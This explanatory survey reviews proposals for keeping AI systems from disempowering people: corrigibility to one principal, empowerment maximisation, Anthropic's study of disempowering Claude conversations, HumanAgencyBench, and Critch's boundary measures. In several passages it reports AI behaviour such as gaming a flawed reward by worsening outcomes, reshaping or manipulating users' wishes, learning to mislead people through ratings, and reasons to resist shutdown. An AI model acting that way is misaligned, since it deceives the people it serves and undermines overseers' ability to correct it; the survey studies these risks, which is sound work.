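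Opposite goals are much less of a problem when they are goals that one person might have. Turner points out that an AI could give the person a lot of money and shut down, and she could spend it on whichever goal turned out to be hers. But if Ana wants a road built, Ben wants it stopped, and the AI gives them both money, each spends it against the other.

A designer could allow trade-offs between people, as Heitzig and Potham do when they combine everyone's power in one score, but then no single goal is guaranteed protection. Their analysis also leaves out a person's ability to influence what other people can attain, and Ana and Ben have this influence over each other. The no-negative-change reward in considerate reinforcement learning stops one person's gain from cancelling another's loss, though the AI can still cause the loss if the reward for its own task is large enough. Another option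 is to protect only goals about a person's own affairs, so that Ben's opinion of Ana's tree no longer counts. This comes close to drawing a boundary around each of them.

### Serving only one person

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, avoid most of these conflicts by specifying whose control the AI should support. They propose training language models and similar systems to have only one goal, which is to empower a designated principal (a person or group) to understand, correct and control them. The AI would have no other goal to protect, so it would have no reason of its own to resist a shutdown.

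The paper's appendix contains short stories meant to teach a model this behaviour, and they show that it leaves out people other than the principal. In these stories, when the principal tells the AI to photograph strangers in public without their consent, the right response is to set up the camera. An AI told to cut waiting times at a clinic gets it wrong if it gives elderly patients extra time at the cost of efficiency. If the principal orders the AI to kill a burglar, it should warn that killing is irreversible and suggest disabling the man instead, but kill him if the principal insists.

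Other people get some protection indirectly. The AI is supposed to be cautious about side effects, and it removes a rusty nail partly because the nail could irreversibly injure someone the principal cares about, but that reason doesn't extend to strangers. Potham and Harms call for certified principals, audits, legal liability and technical limits on some harmful actions whatever the principal orders. Those limits would have to protect bystanders because the AI's objective does not.

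Conflicts return when the principal is a group. In one story, one member wants the AI to mass-produce a drug and another tells it not to. It can't obey both, so it doesn't produce the drug, because that is less likely to have unexpected consequences. In another, some members order it to stop listening to the rest, and it refuses unless everyone agrees. But if a single member orders it to shut down, it alerts the others and then complies, even though it suspects a power struggle.

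The proposal is largely untested. Harms said in an interview with Wilbin, recorded in October 2025, that essentially no empirical work had followed. He has also abandoned the formula he had proposed as a possible training reward. The formula subtracted a score for how well things turn out when a person's actions match her actual values. Because a person's actions usually do match her values, an AI could have raised its reward by making the real outcome as bad as possible.

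## When do more options fail to protect a person?

Unlike non-obstruction and individual power, empowerment does not require anyone to list the goals a person might have. Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argued that this is its great strength, because an AI that empowered people could keep them safe without a detailed model of their values. In a long online discussion of the essay, critics described several ways a person could gain options and still end up worse off.

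### Why different goals call for the same first steps

Cannell's case rests on instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to rely on the same means, which was also Turner and colleagues' explanation for why random goals worked in attainable utility preservation. For people, those means include health, money, knowledge and influence. The further ahead a person plans, the less her particular goal affects what would help her now. In a reply to a critic, Cannell put this in symbols:

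$$\lim_{\beta\to 1} f\Big(\sum_{t}\beta^{t}P(w_t)\Big)\approx f\Big(\sum_{t}\beta^{t}V(w_t)\Big)$$

Here w_t is the state of the world at time t, V is how much the person values that state, P is her power in it, and f is a planner that finds the best course of action for a given total. As the discount factor β approaches 1, the distant future counts almost as much as today, and planning for her power is supposed to lead to the same actions as planning for what she values.

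Cannell added that people's values change. An AI that locked in a model of someone's present tastes might serve that person badly later, whereas power would still be useful to them. The "almost" in the title refers to the short term, for which Cannell would have the AI learn what people like.

The equation is plausible for a goal at the end of a long plan, but it fails for things people enjoy along the way. Suppose a woman receives $100 a year, a concert ticket costs $100, and she values only concerts. If her savings earn no interest, her best plan is to go to one concert a year, however patient she is. But she would maximise her power by never buying a ticket, which would leave her after fifty years with $5,000 and no concerts attended.

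### Saving and spending

Charlie Steiner made this objection in a general form in the discussion of the essay. An AI whose only goal is for a person to be powerful has a reason to stop her from using her power, because she may use it up. It also has a reason to change her into someone who wants power for its own sake. Steiner compared this to rivers running into the ocean, because she would end up the same as everyone else whatever she valued at the start.

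Cannell agreed that an AI maximising empowerment favours saving, but thought that much spending exchanges one kind of power for another. Paying for dinner with friends strengthens friendships, and paying for a submarine trip brings knowledge and a good story. Only a few cases, such as an expensive meal eaten alone at home, are pure spending. For those, designers could give the AI the same discount rate as the person, or combine long-term empowerment with learned preferences for the short term.

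That last suggestion gives up part of the method's advantage, because somebody then has to decide where the short term ends. A critic pointed out that the AI will be short-sighted if the cut-off is too early and will never let her spend anything if it is too late. The AI would also need a way to weigh an evening's music now against a bit of empowerment later, which it can't get from counting options.

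On the concern that an AI might change what she wants, Cannell replied that a very capable AI could make her rich more easily than it could make her good at making money. Cannell added that the AI would have to preserve her identity, or it would be empowering somebody else. Steiner objected that the AI could still change anything about her that its test of identity left out. Cannell partly agreed, accepting that without a way to preserve identity, the AI would favor people constantly sacrificing for the long term.

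### Mistakes and strong optimisation

More power also lets people make bigger mistakes. One participant in the discussion observed that a person might prefer not to be able to destroy the sun with a typo, even though that ability would increase her empowerment.

Defenders of the proposal answer that the AI should calculate a person's power from its own understanding of the world, not the person's. A toddler doesn't know why there is a gate at the top of the stairs, but a bad fall would take away far more of the toddler's options than the gate does. This approach works for mistakes that destroy later options, but it doesn't help a woman who sells a painting she loves for its full price and regrets it, because the money gives her about as many options as the painting did.

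A powerful AI might also raise the score in a way nobody intended. A critic imagined an AI that puts a person in front of a box that scrambles her keystrokes and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Every sequence of keys leads to a different universe, so she has enormous empowerment, but she can't tell which sequences lead to a universe she would like.

Cannell had raised a related problem in the essay. Anyone could, in principle, type the codes that control billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a naive calculation would treat that money as theirs. The remedy is to count only what a person could realistically work out how to do. That would also deal with the scrambling box, but the AI would then need a model of how she thinks, which individual power also requires.

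Cannell nevertheless considered empowerment an unusually safe target, because the plans for nearly all reasonable goals converge on it. But that argument concerns the ideal quantity, and an AI would have to use an approximation. The variance measure that nearly stopped a simulated cook from cooking was meant as one. Another participant doubted that an AI would learn a reliable concept of empowerment from everyday examples, because they had tried to think how to spend a trillion dollars on empowering a pet turtle and could not.

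### Giving up options on purpose

Sometimes people want fewer options. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues call this perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment. A couple who have a child can travel to far fewer places on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that stops people having children. If the couple could choose among 32 destinations before and 8 afterwards, an assistant that maximises empowerment would count having the child as a loss of 2 bits of empowerment.

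People make some commitments in order to give up options. A critic of Cannell's proposal gave the example of an environmental protester tied to a tree. If she could walk away at any moment, the loggers would have less reason to take her seriously.

JenniferRM, another participant, asked what the AI would do if someone decided to die after 500 years of a full life. Cannell replied that an AI concerned only with that person's empowerment would never want them to die, and argued that any well-aligned AI would prevent suicide because it could relieve the suffering behind the wish. Somebody else pointed out that several countries permit euthanasia. Cannell accepted that the equation does not hold for a person with this wish.

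A measure of wellbeing handles commitments better than a measure of options does, provided that it reflects what people actually want. When a couple have a child they want, their expected reward goes up even though their empowerment goes down. If the AI is wrong about people's wishes, a measure of options does better. Suppose the AI mistakenly believes that another couple want children, and swaps their city flat for a house beside a remote village school. Their estimated wellbeing would rise, and only a measure of options would show what they had lost.

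### Coming to depend on the help

Suppose a woman moves abroad and speaks the language well enough to deal with 8 local offices, which gives her 3 bits of empowerment. A translation program raises this to 16 offices, or 4 bits. She stops practising, and two years later she could deal with only 2 without the program, or 1 bit. Her score stays at 4 bits as long as the program works.

Comparing her options with the program on and off makes the program look more useful as her own ability declines: it seems to add 1 bit at first and 3 bits after two years. A better comparison is between her options now and those she would have had if she had never used the program. Turner proposed a similar baseline for harms that build up across a series of AIs.

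A measure of wellbeing might also miss the problem. If she is content and the program keeps running, her expected reward is high. It falls only if the calculation includes the chance of a breakdown, or if she values speaking the language herself. Considerate reinforcement learning also assigns each person a fixed way of behaving, so it can't model a decline in her skills. Measuring her options with the program switched off would reveal the loss.

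Some evidence suggests that people start to wait for help when an assistant offers it unasked. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) tested such an assistant. Several participants described waiting for it to step in, and some were frustrated when it didn't. Three others wanted more control over when help appeared. The waiting and frustration are early signs of reliance, and the study leaves it to longer trials to test whether people's sense of their own competence changes.

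### Wanting something else while every door stays open

An AI can also change what a person wants without removing any of her options. In the room with four exits, suppose she used to take the north door seven times in ten and each of the others one time in ten. An assistant then talks her into favouring the east door just as strongly. Her empowerment stays at 2 bits and her effective empowerment stays at 1.36 bits, so the change in her preference affects neither measure.

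A measure of wellbeing based on her old wishes would show that she is worse off, while one based on her new wishes might show that she is better off. Using her new wishes gives an AI a reason to encourage wishes that are easy to satisfy, as with the restaurant assistant whose users all came to prefer noodles. Using her old wishes isn't a complete solution, because it would also penalise a good teacher who gave her a new interest.

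In other cases, measuring a person's options works better than checking whether her present wishes are met. Suppose the assistant locks three of the four doors and persuades her to love the fourth room. She now has everything she wants, but her empowerment has fallen from 2 bits to 0.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew argued in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) that AIs designed to do what people intend will tend to reshape those intentions. Complicated wishes are hard to satisfy, so an AI that optimises for approval will drift towards making people simpler and more predictable. People may not object, because they can feel in control when they aren't.

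The group also ran simulations in which truthful, non-coercive AIs advised simple learning agents. The AIs could drastically change the agents' values even when their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulations show that small, repeated influences can add up under the group's assumptions, but they don't measure how strongly a real AI influences a real person.

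Mitelut and colleagues therefore want an AI to evaluate people's agency separately from its task. They start with the sum of the values of all the goals open to a person, and then change the weight of any goal that the AI's action makes worse:

$$K'=\sum_i U_i\, f(g_i'),\qquad U_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f(g_i')\ge f(g_i)\\ \zeta_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

f(g_i) is the value of goal i before the action, taking into account both how good it is for her and how able she is to attain it. f(g_i′) is its value afterwards. The weight ζ_i is meant to stop gains on some goals from justifying the complete loss of another. Taken literally, the formula fails in exactly that case. If an action destroys a goal, f(g_i′) is 0, and ζ_i times 0 is 0 whatever the weight. Suppose she has two goals worth 10 each. Destroying one and raising the other to 25 would still increase the total from 20 to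 25. A penalty on the size of the drop would avoid this.

Even a corrected formula would not capture the problem that prompted it. The formula scores the goals open to a person, and an AI could talk her out of pursuing one without making it harder to attain.

### Beliefs, values and actions in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such effects in 1.5 million conversations between the public and Claude from one week in December 2025. When the paper came out, two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

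Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into thinking that economic needs should come first. Or she might understand the facts and care about the forest, but ask the AI to write her public comment and end up submitting something she doesn't believe. In all three cases she could still have submitted any comment she liked, so her empowerment is unchanged.

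The concept of situational disempowerment is about "outcomes, not capacities". A prisoner who understands her position and acts on her own values is not situationally disempowered, although she has very few options. The measures in bits, by contrast, reflect her confinement but not whether her beliefs are true.

One version of Claude screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers mainly rated the *potential* for disempowerment, because a person's real values are rarely clear from a transcript. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and below 1% of those about software development.

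They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as users acting on false beliefs or regretting what they had done. To find out whether users liked conversations like these, they examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down.

| What the AI may distort | Conversations with signs that it did | Ratings where there was moderate or severe potential | Ratings where there were signs of harm |
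|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.048% | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | None found | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 0.018% | Above average | Below average |

Some users sent AI-written messages to romantic partners or relatives and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most users who adopted false beliefs kept believing them, which may be why they still gave good ratings. An AI that measured wellbeing by ratings could therefore learn to mislead people, and counting their options would not reveal it.

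The ratings are weaker evidence that people *prefer* to be misled, because they cover whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that imitates human ratings and is used to train AI. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the responses it scored highest did not much change how often answers were disempowering.

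The rates are rough. The stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The signs of harm are also probably undercounted, because someone who regrets taking the AI's advice may never tell it.

The researchers don't treat every lost skill as disempowerment. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS can still see the world accurately and act on her values. They would count the translation program as disempowering only if losing the language made its user less able to do those things. A measure of the user's options with the program off would count the loss either way.

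### Who decides which options are good?

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested how AI assistants behave rather than what happens to their users. They define human agency as the capacity to "willfully shape" one's future by acting. They chose six assistant behaviours that they think support it: asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation, helping users learn, not manipulating their values, leaving important decisions to them, and declining to become their partner or professional adviser.

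The test gave 25 language models 500 artificial requests for each behaviour, and one of those models, OpenAI's o3, also scored all the answers. Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for avoiding value manipulation. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25%. In the value manipulation requests, a user had to choose between an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, and a conventional one, such as money. The assistant lost points for steering her towards the conventional one. The newest models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are now more than a year old. Each request was tested in a single exchange, which is too short for dependence to develop.

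Two of the six behaviours require an assistant to refuse a user's request. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some people would prefer an assistant with a lower score. In a study, 468 participants also disagreed about how to score the answers. The average agreement between one participant and the rest was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

This disagreement is part of the case for counting options. If designers decide that a submarine trip is a good use of money and a lottery ticket is not, their AI may impose that opinion on millions of people. That is paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. Counting options treats the trip and the ticket alike. Sharma and colleagues share part of this concern, warning that even a well-meaning AI risks disempowering people if it replaces their value judgments with its own. Heitzig and Potham's robot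 illustrates how an AI that allows for human error can start deciding for people. It shortens menus and may mislead people in order to give them more power.

Counting options does not entirely avoid paternalism, because somebody still has to decide which differences between outcomes matter. Maximising the count is also paternalistic, since an assistant that did so would work against a couple who want a child. The argument works better for an AI that merely avoids removing people's options itself. Such an AI would let the couple have their child and the concert-goer buy her ticket, because they, not the AI, would be giving up the options.

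An AI that preserves people's options has difficulty when a person asks it to help her give something up, for instance by locking away her savings until she retires. It could make an exception when she consents. One participant in the discussion of Cannell's essay proposed an AI that asks people before empowering them. But consent protects her only if the AI did not produce the wish behind it. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that keeping the final choice does not by itself give a user control, and that a system can steer people through the options it shows them. She could approve every step and still reach an outcome she would never have chosen. Work on boundaries approaches this problem by examining how an influence enters a person's mind.

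## How is a boundary defined and a breach of it measured?

An assistant can change what a person wants by giving her good reasons, showing her faked photographs or drugging her coffee. Counting her options may not distinguish between these methods. Researchers who study boundaries look instead at the route an influence takes, especially whether it reaches her through her senses or bypasses them.

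### What a Markov blanket is

A family in a house with a high fence and closed shutters might know about the street only from a doorbell camera. Watching the street would help a stranger guess what the family is thinking about, because a parade outside would make the family think about parades. The camera's footage screens off the inside of the house from the outside, meaning that a stranger who has already seen the footage would learn nothing more about the family by watching the street.

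In symbols, if v is the state of the inside, e the state of the outside and b the state of the boundary between them, then

$$p(v,e\mid b)=p(v\mid b)\,p(e\mid b)$$

The computer scientist Judea Pearl called a set of variables with this property a Markov blanket. A cell membrane is roughly a Markov blanket, since the fluid around a cell affects the chemistry inside only through what the membrane lets in.

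Real boundaries leak, and conditional mutual information measures how much. It is the amount by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z:

$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=H(X\mid Z)-H(X\mid Y,Z)$$

For a perfect blanket, I(V; E | B) is 0 bits. If a window is open and the family can hear the parade, the value is above zero, because the footage no longer accounts for everything they know about the street.

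### Critch's definition

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, used this idea in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) to define a living system broadly enough to include a cell, a person or a nation. The definition has four parts. A living system is a part of the world. It has a boundary that approximately separates its inside, which Critch calls the viscera, from everything else. Some features of the boundary are active and carry influence outwards, while others are passive and carry it inwards. The boundary and the viscera together make decisions that maintain all four properties.

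For a woman at home, the viscera V include her thoughts and organs. The active boundary A is what she says and does, the passive boundary P is what her senses register, and the environment E is the rest of the world. Every detail of the world belongs to exactly one of the four, but they need not be separate regions of space.

If the boundary is perfect, her thoughts and actions at the next moment depend on her present thoughts, actions and perceptions, but not directly on the environment. Infiltration measures how far this fails:

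$$\text{Infil}(\phi)=\operatorname{Agg}_{t\ge 0}\; I_\phi\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t\mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big)$$

Exfiltration measures leaks in the other direction:

$$\text{Exfil}(\phi)=\operatorname{Agg}_{t\ge 0}\; I_\phi\big((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\,V_t\mid A_t,P_t,E_t\big)$$

Here φ is a probability distribution over whole histories of the world, and Agg is a way of combining the moments, such as taking the average or the maximum.

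Suppose a machine outside the woman's house tosses a fair coin, and each time step lasts an hour. If the machine sends the result to her doorbell screen, it appears there one hour after the toss, and she has read it an hour after that. Her thoughts one hour after the toss don't depend on the coin, so infiltration is 0 bits. Now suppose the machine instead pumps an odourless sedative through a vent on heads, and she is asleep one hour after the toss. Nothing she was thinking, doing or perceiving predicted the coin, but whether she is asleep reveals it completely, so infiltration is 1 bit. If the gas works only half the time, infiltration is 0.31 bits.

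To measure exfiltration, suppose a voter has privately chosen between two candidates, and both choices seem equally likely to outsiders. If she announces her choice, the information leaves through her actions and exfiltration is 0 bits. If a scanner in the street reads the choice from her brain, exfiltration is 1 bit, or 0.53 bits if the scanner is right nine times out of ten.

Infiltration depends on the route a message takes, not on its effect on her. Good reasons and faked photographs both reach her through her eyes, so both can score 0 bits, however much they change her mind. The drugged coffee is harder to classify. An undetectable drug bypasses the passive boundary if that boundary includes only what she notices. If it includes everything that touches her tongue, the drug enters through the boundary and scores 0.

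The length of a time step also matters. With two-hour steps, the doorbell message can appear and be read within a single step. Her thoughts at the next step then reveal the coin although her present perceptions don't, so the formula counts an ordinary message as a 1-bit breach. Critch did not think the length of the steps was crucial. In the comments on the post, Scott Garrabrant, who also works on how to separate agents from their surroundings, praised the definition but objected to its treatment of time. He also doubted that every boundary can be split cleanly into actions and perceptions, since a hand gripping a rail, for example, both acts and perceives. Critch suggested assigning each feature to whichever side controls it more, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors.

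### Decisions that keep the boundary going

The last part of the definition concerns a decision rule r, which gives probabilities for the system's next viscera and actions based on its viscera, actions and perceptions. The environment is not an input to the rule, so the rule can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero.

If the rule's error is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of the measures Critch suggests, then the smallest error any such rule can achieve at a given step equals the infiltration at that step. This divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to describe what happened when using the rule's predictions instead of the true probabilities. In the sedative example, the best rule gives her an even chance of being asleep, while anyone who saw the coin would be certain, so the rule's error is 1 bit.

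To survive as a decision-maker, the system must also choose actions that keep the rule accurate. For example, a woman who looks before crossing the road will probably still make decisions in much the same way tomorrow. But her choices can be enough only if the environment is also hospitable.

Critch uses the decision rule to explain how a crossing can be harmless. Two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, open their membranes to exchange DNA. If each opens its membrane because its own decision rule led it to, the DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it.

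### Why start from boundaries instead of preferences?

In the sequel, *«Boundaries», Part 3b* (2022), Critch proposes treating boundaries "as more fundamental than preferences". Different observers can, in principle, measure the flow of information across a boundary and get the same number of bits, but they can only infer a person's preferences from her behaviour. For example, it is easier to agree that somebody climbed over a fence than on how much the owner minded. Critch therefore expects boundaries to have a special role in bargaining between agents that want different things. In the earlier post, he speculates that colonies of living systems tend to develop standard ways of respecting each other's boundaries, and that somebody could prove a theorem about this. Neither post contains such a theorem.

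Viruses make it harder to define a breach without referring to preferences. Many viruses enter a cell because the cell lets them in, much as it lets in nutrients, and not by breaking through its membrane. A reader of a later post on boundaries asked how to distinguish the two cases without mentioning what is good for the cell. Critch's fourth condition partly answers this, because nutrients keep the cell's decision-making going and the virus ends it. But that answer relies on the cell's survival as well as on counting bits, and it doesn't cover an influence that changes what a person wants while leaving them alive and healthy.

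Critch has no rule for when to let someone change your preferences. Bayes' theorem specifies how beliefs should change in response to evidence, but preferences have no equivalent. Critch calls letting someone change them "a profound kind of vulnerability", yet people do it constantly, and it helps them cooperate. Critch hopes that principles might come from the study of embryos, whose cells open and close channels to one another as they build a body.

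### Too much impact, and an electrician

Critch also restates the aim of impact measures in terms of living systems. An AI has done enough when its work sustains a living or life-supporting system, such as when a person has enough food or a road is smooth enough not to damage cars. It has done too much when it violates such a system's boundary, for example by invading someone's privacy, moving money between companies without permission or destroying a park to build a road.

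This would give the robot a reason to leave a stranger's garden alone even if the designers never assigned points to the flowers. But the result then depends on the list of protected systems. Critch includes the park and the companies' accounts in that list. Critch says approximate Markov blankets can describe their boundaries too, but does not work out the variables for any of them.

People often want someone to cross a boundary for a limited purpose. In Critch's example, your home is normally supposed to change only through your decisions, but you open it to an electrician for repairs. The electrician may not sneak in to unplug a heater, even to prevent an electrical fault, or make your thermostat send emails to your mother from your account, although that involves only electrical equipment. But if the electrician overhears a phone call and jokes about it, nobody needs to complain to the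 company.

Critch calls an agent that works this way a scoped consequentialist. It has a goal, such as a working thermostat, and a scope, which limits what it may use, affect or even think about to reach that goal. Critch argues against including the scope in the goal as a penalty. With a penalty, a large enough gain could justify sending the emails.

The infiltration formula measures how predictable an outside influence is, but doesn't account for consent. An anaesthetist and a poisoner may inject the same drug into the same vein. If the patient knows that the anaesthetist's injection is due at noon, the formula gives about 0 bits, because the injection is already predictable from her own thoughts. It would also give about 0 bits for a poisoning that she knew was coming and couldn't prevent.

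### Safety as an intact membrane

Chris Lakin, in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, suggested that much of what people mean by an agent's safety could be formalised as preserving its membrane. Bacteria die when their membranes fail, nations lose sovereignty when others invade, and people lose mental integrity when others manipulate them. Lakin would measure the damage by infiltration, and perhaps track exfiltration to protect privacy. The proposal covers only bare-minimum safety. A person with an intact membrane keeps control of what is inside it, but has no guarantee that good things will happen to her outside it.

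David Dalrymple (davidad) hoped to use boundaries in a larger AI safety plan backed by about £50 million from the UK government. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue with Lakin, his narrower aim was to formalise rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. Both agreed that somebody would have to specify clean air, clean water and a few other necessities separately.

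The answers davidad gave to a reader who asked Lakin what counts as piercing a membrane show why the list is separate. Under davidad's definition, an action pierces a boundary if it makes a simplified model of the person predict less accurately than a model that lets influences cross the boundary anywhere.

| Action | Does it pierce her boundary? | davidad's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting her by speaking | Probably not | Ordinary speech arrives through the senses |
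| Destroying all her food sources | Almost surely not | Food needs a separate goal |
| Not sharing a cure when she is dying | No | Withholding help is not an impact |
| Enclosing her house in concrete while she is inside | Probably | People can normally walk to nearby streets |
| Giving her food she would have bought | Probably not | She can still refuse it |
| Offering a bad trade that she will accept because of someone else's advertisement | No | The person offering it did not corrupt her judgment |
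| Showing her the advertisement | Maybe | It depends on whether the effect is within the normal range |

An AI could therefore starve a person without piercing her boundary. The concrete also raises the baseline problem again, because davidad thought that adding more concrete around someone already effectively imprisoned would not count as a breach.

The last row matters most for persuasion, and davidad called it "a weak point". Familiar forms of advertising are already harmful, so a rule that permits whatever is normal permits a good deal of harm. One drastic remedy davidad suggested is to forbid autonomous superhuman AIs from communicating with people at all, and to have weaker AIs reject any proposed action that amounts to a message.

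Other readers looked for harms that no membrane could stop. One suggested that an enemy who knows a man well could create minds the man would care about and hurt them without telling him, so nothing would cross his boundary. Another suspected that every definition of a membrane either leaves easy ways to destroy the agent or forbids ordinary contact between people. Nobody in the discussion proved this, but the table shows how hard it is to avoid both faults.

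An AI that protected people's skin too strictly would, as davidad pointed out, stop a surgeon from removing a tumour. Preventing this requires what davidad calls boundary protocols, which would let people open their boundaries on agreed terms, but davidad did not yet see how to work out the mathematics.

### A leak that never varies

The sedative scored 1 bit because the machine tossed a coin. If the machine pumps the gas every hour, its state is never uncertain, so infiltration is 0 bits even though the woman never wakes up. If it pumps the gas at random in one hour out of a thousand, infiltration is about 0.011 bits. The measure depends on φ, the assumed distribution over histories, and people may disagree about which histories to include.

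The choice of Agg also matters. If the machine tosses its coin in only one hour out of a thousand and is otherwise off, the maximum is 1 bit but the average is 0.001 bits, so a designer who averages over a lifetime could miss almost any brief breach.

Someone could switch the vent on and off at random and see whether the woman falls asleep. This intervention would reveal the leak however rarely the machine normally used the vent. DeepMind (2022) took a similar causal approach to finding agents, which it defined as systems that adapt their behaviour when the effects of their actions change. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) used randomised interventions to measure influence in each direction between an agent and its environment, but the observer still chooses where the agent ends. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) also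 combines measures of information with interventions, in cellular automata (grids of cells that change by simple rules). It finds individuals nested inside larger individuals, as cells are in organisms, but somebody has to specify which sets of states an experimenter can control independently.

For people, most of these interventions would have to be simulated, because an experiment that reveals a leak in a real person's boundary also breaches that boundary. The result would then be only as accurate as the simulation of the person.

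### Following an agent that moves

Abram Demski's *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) presents a different objection, which Sam Eisenstat raised. Suppose a model of the world has one variable for each small region of space at each moment, and a grasshopper will jump left or right depending on what it hears. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables, chosen before anyone knows which way the grasshopper will jump. If the blanket surrounds both landing places, it includes empty air, and if it surrounds neither, it leaves out the grasshopper after it lands. Someone could instead start with a model that has a variable for the grasshopper, but they would already have identified the agent and wouldn't need a blanket to find it.

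John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agents, replied that the argument applies only to blankets made of nodes in a fixed network. The blanket could instead be a quantity such as the temperature of the grasshopper's surface, wherever that surface is. Demski accepted this and added a note to the post saying that the argument relied on an unnecessary assumption. Eisenstat was only partly satisfied, because a quantity defined this way may have no place in the network of causes, and Critch needs causes to distinguish perceptions from actions. Another reader argued that Critch's boundary was never a fixed set of nodes, because it is a function of the whole state of the world. That seems right, but the definition doesn't specify how to find the function.

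Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, developed an algorithm for finding Markov blankets. It labels each small element of a system as inside an object, on its boundary or in its environment, and the labels can change from moment to moment. It can therefore follow a flame along a fuse, even though the flame's material keeps changing. It also correctly labelled the parts of a Newton's cradle and a simulated cell. These systems are simpler than a person, but they show that a blanket doesn't have to stay in one place.

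Finding several agents at once is harder. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (Zarncke, 2025) describes a program that groups variables by their mutual information and then tests whether each group has a boundary, allowing a small leak ε. When simulated agents shared resources or interacted, the program quickly merged them into one. It also treated separate solar panels as a single agent if they all responded to the sun in the same way. A method that merges interacting agents might well treat a married couple, or a person and her assistant, as one system with no boundary between them. Zarncke also acknowledges that the calculation needs the internal variables, which nobody can read from a human mind. This limit affects any attempt to measure infiltration in people.

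### A blanket with nothing inside it

Even a perfect Markov blanket does not necessarily mark the edge of anything. Beck and Ramstead state that its presence shows only that there is one possible way to divide a system in two.

In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) tested the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that anything that persists apart from its surroundings has a Markov blanket. The test used a simulation of two chemicals that react and spread, forming spots that grow, divide, compete for material and die. If the theory is right, knowing what happens at a spot's edge should remove the statistical link between its inside and the area around it.

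The link between the two sides was 0.11 bits. Taking account of the chemicals' flow across the edge raised it to 0.19 bits. This makes sense because the flow depends on the difference between the two sides, and if you know the difference between two numbers, you can work out one from the other. Taking account of the concentrations at the edge instead lowered the link only slightly, from 0.11 to 0.09 bits.

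Pearson then added a band of the surrounding field to the boundary and measured the link between the inside and whatever lay beyond the band. As a control, the same test was run on empty patches the size of a spot. The results, converted to bits, were:

| Width of band, in pixels | Spots | Empty patches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.05 | about 0 |
| 24 | about 0 | about 0 |

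A band about as wide as a spot's radius screened the spot almost completely. But a thinner band was enough for the empty patches, so good screening didn't distinguish a spot from an empty patch. The experiment suggests that a search for low infiltration alone would find many boundaries that nobody needs to respect. It does not refute Critch's definition, which concerns influence from one moment to the next and also requires decision-making.

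There are two philosophical objections to using Markov blankets to define the boundaries of living systems. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that blankets become meaningful only after someone has identified a living system by other means, such as how it maintains itself. According to *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022), organisms continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries, so they have no stable blanket. Critch's definition partly accommodates these objections because it allows leaks and lets the boundary change with the state of the world. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, goes further and gives every point in space a blanket strength between 0 and 1. On that view, a boundary is a matter of degree, so a designer who wants an AI to respect it has to choose a cut-off.

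One reader of davidad's dialogue with Lakin suggested using the boundaries that the law already protects, at least for property and communities, where several boundaries would be reasonable and the choice among them is a matter of custom. Bodily boundaries can also be unclear. The same reader asked whether the carbon dioxide in one person's breath crosses another person's boundary, and how much ethanol one person could feed another before crossing it.

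## Is preserving options the same as respecting boundaries?

Locking a woman in her house or drugging her coffee crosses a boundary and reduces her options. Many harms do both, so an AI that preserved everyone's options might automatically respect their boundaries, and designers would then need only one of the two ideas.

Preserving options and respecting boundaries have a lot in common. Both protect particular agents, whereas older impact measures protect the state of the world or the AI's own abilities. Neither requires a full account of human values. Designers can compute empowerment from a list of a person's actions and a model of their results, and they can compute infiltration if they know which parts of the world are inside her, which form her boundary and which surround her. Empowerment and infiltration are both amounts of mutual information, so they have the same unit.

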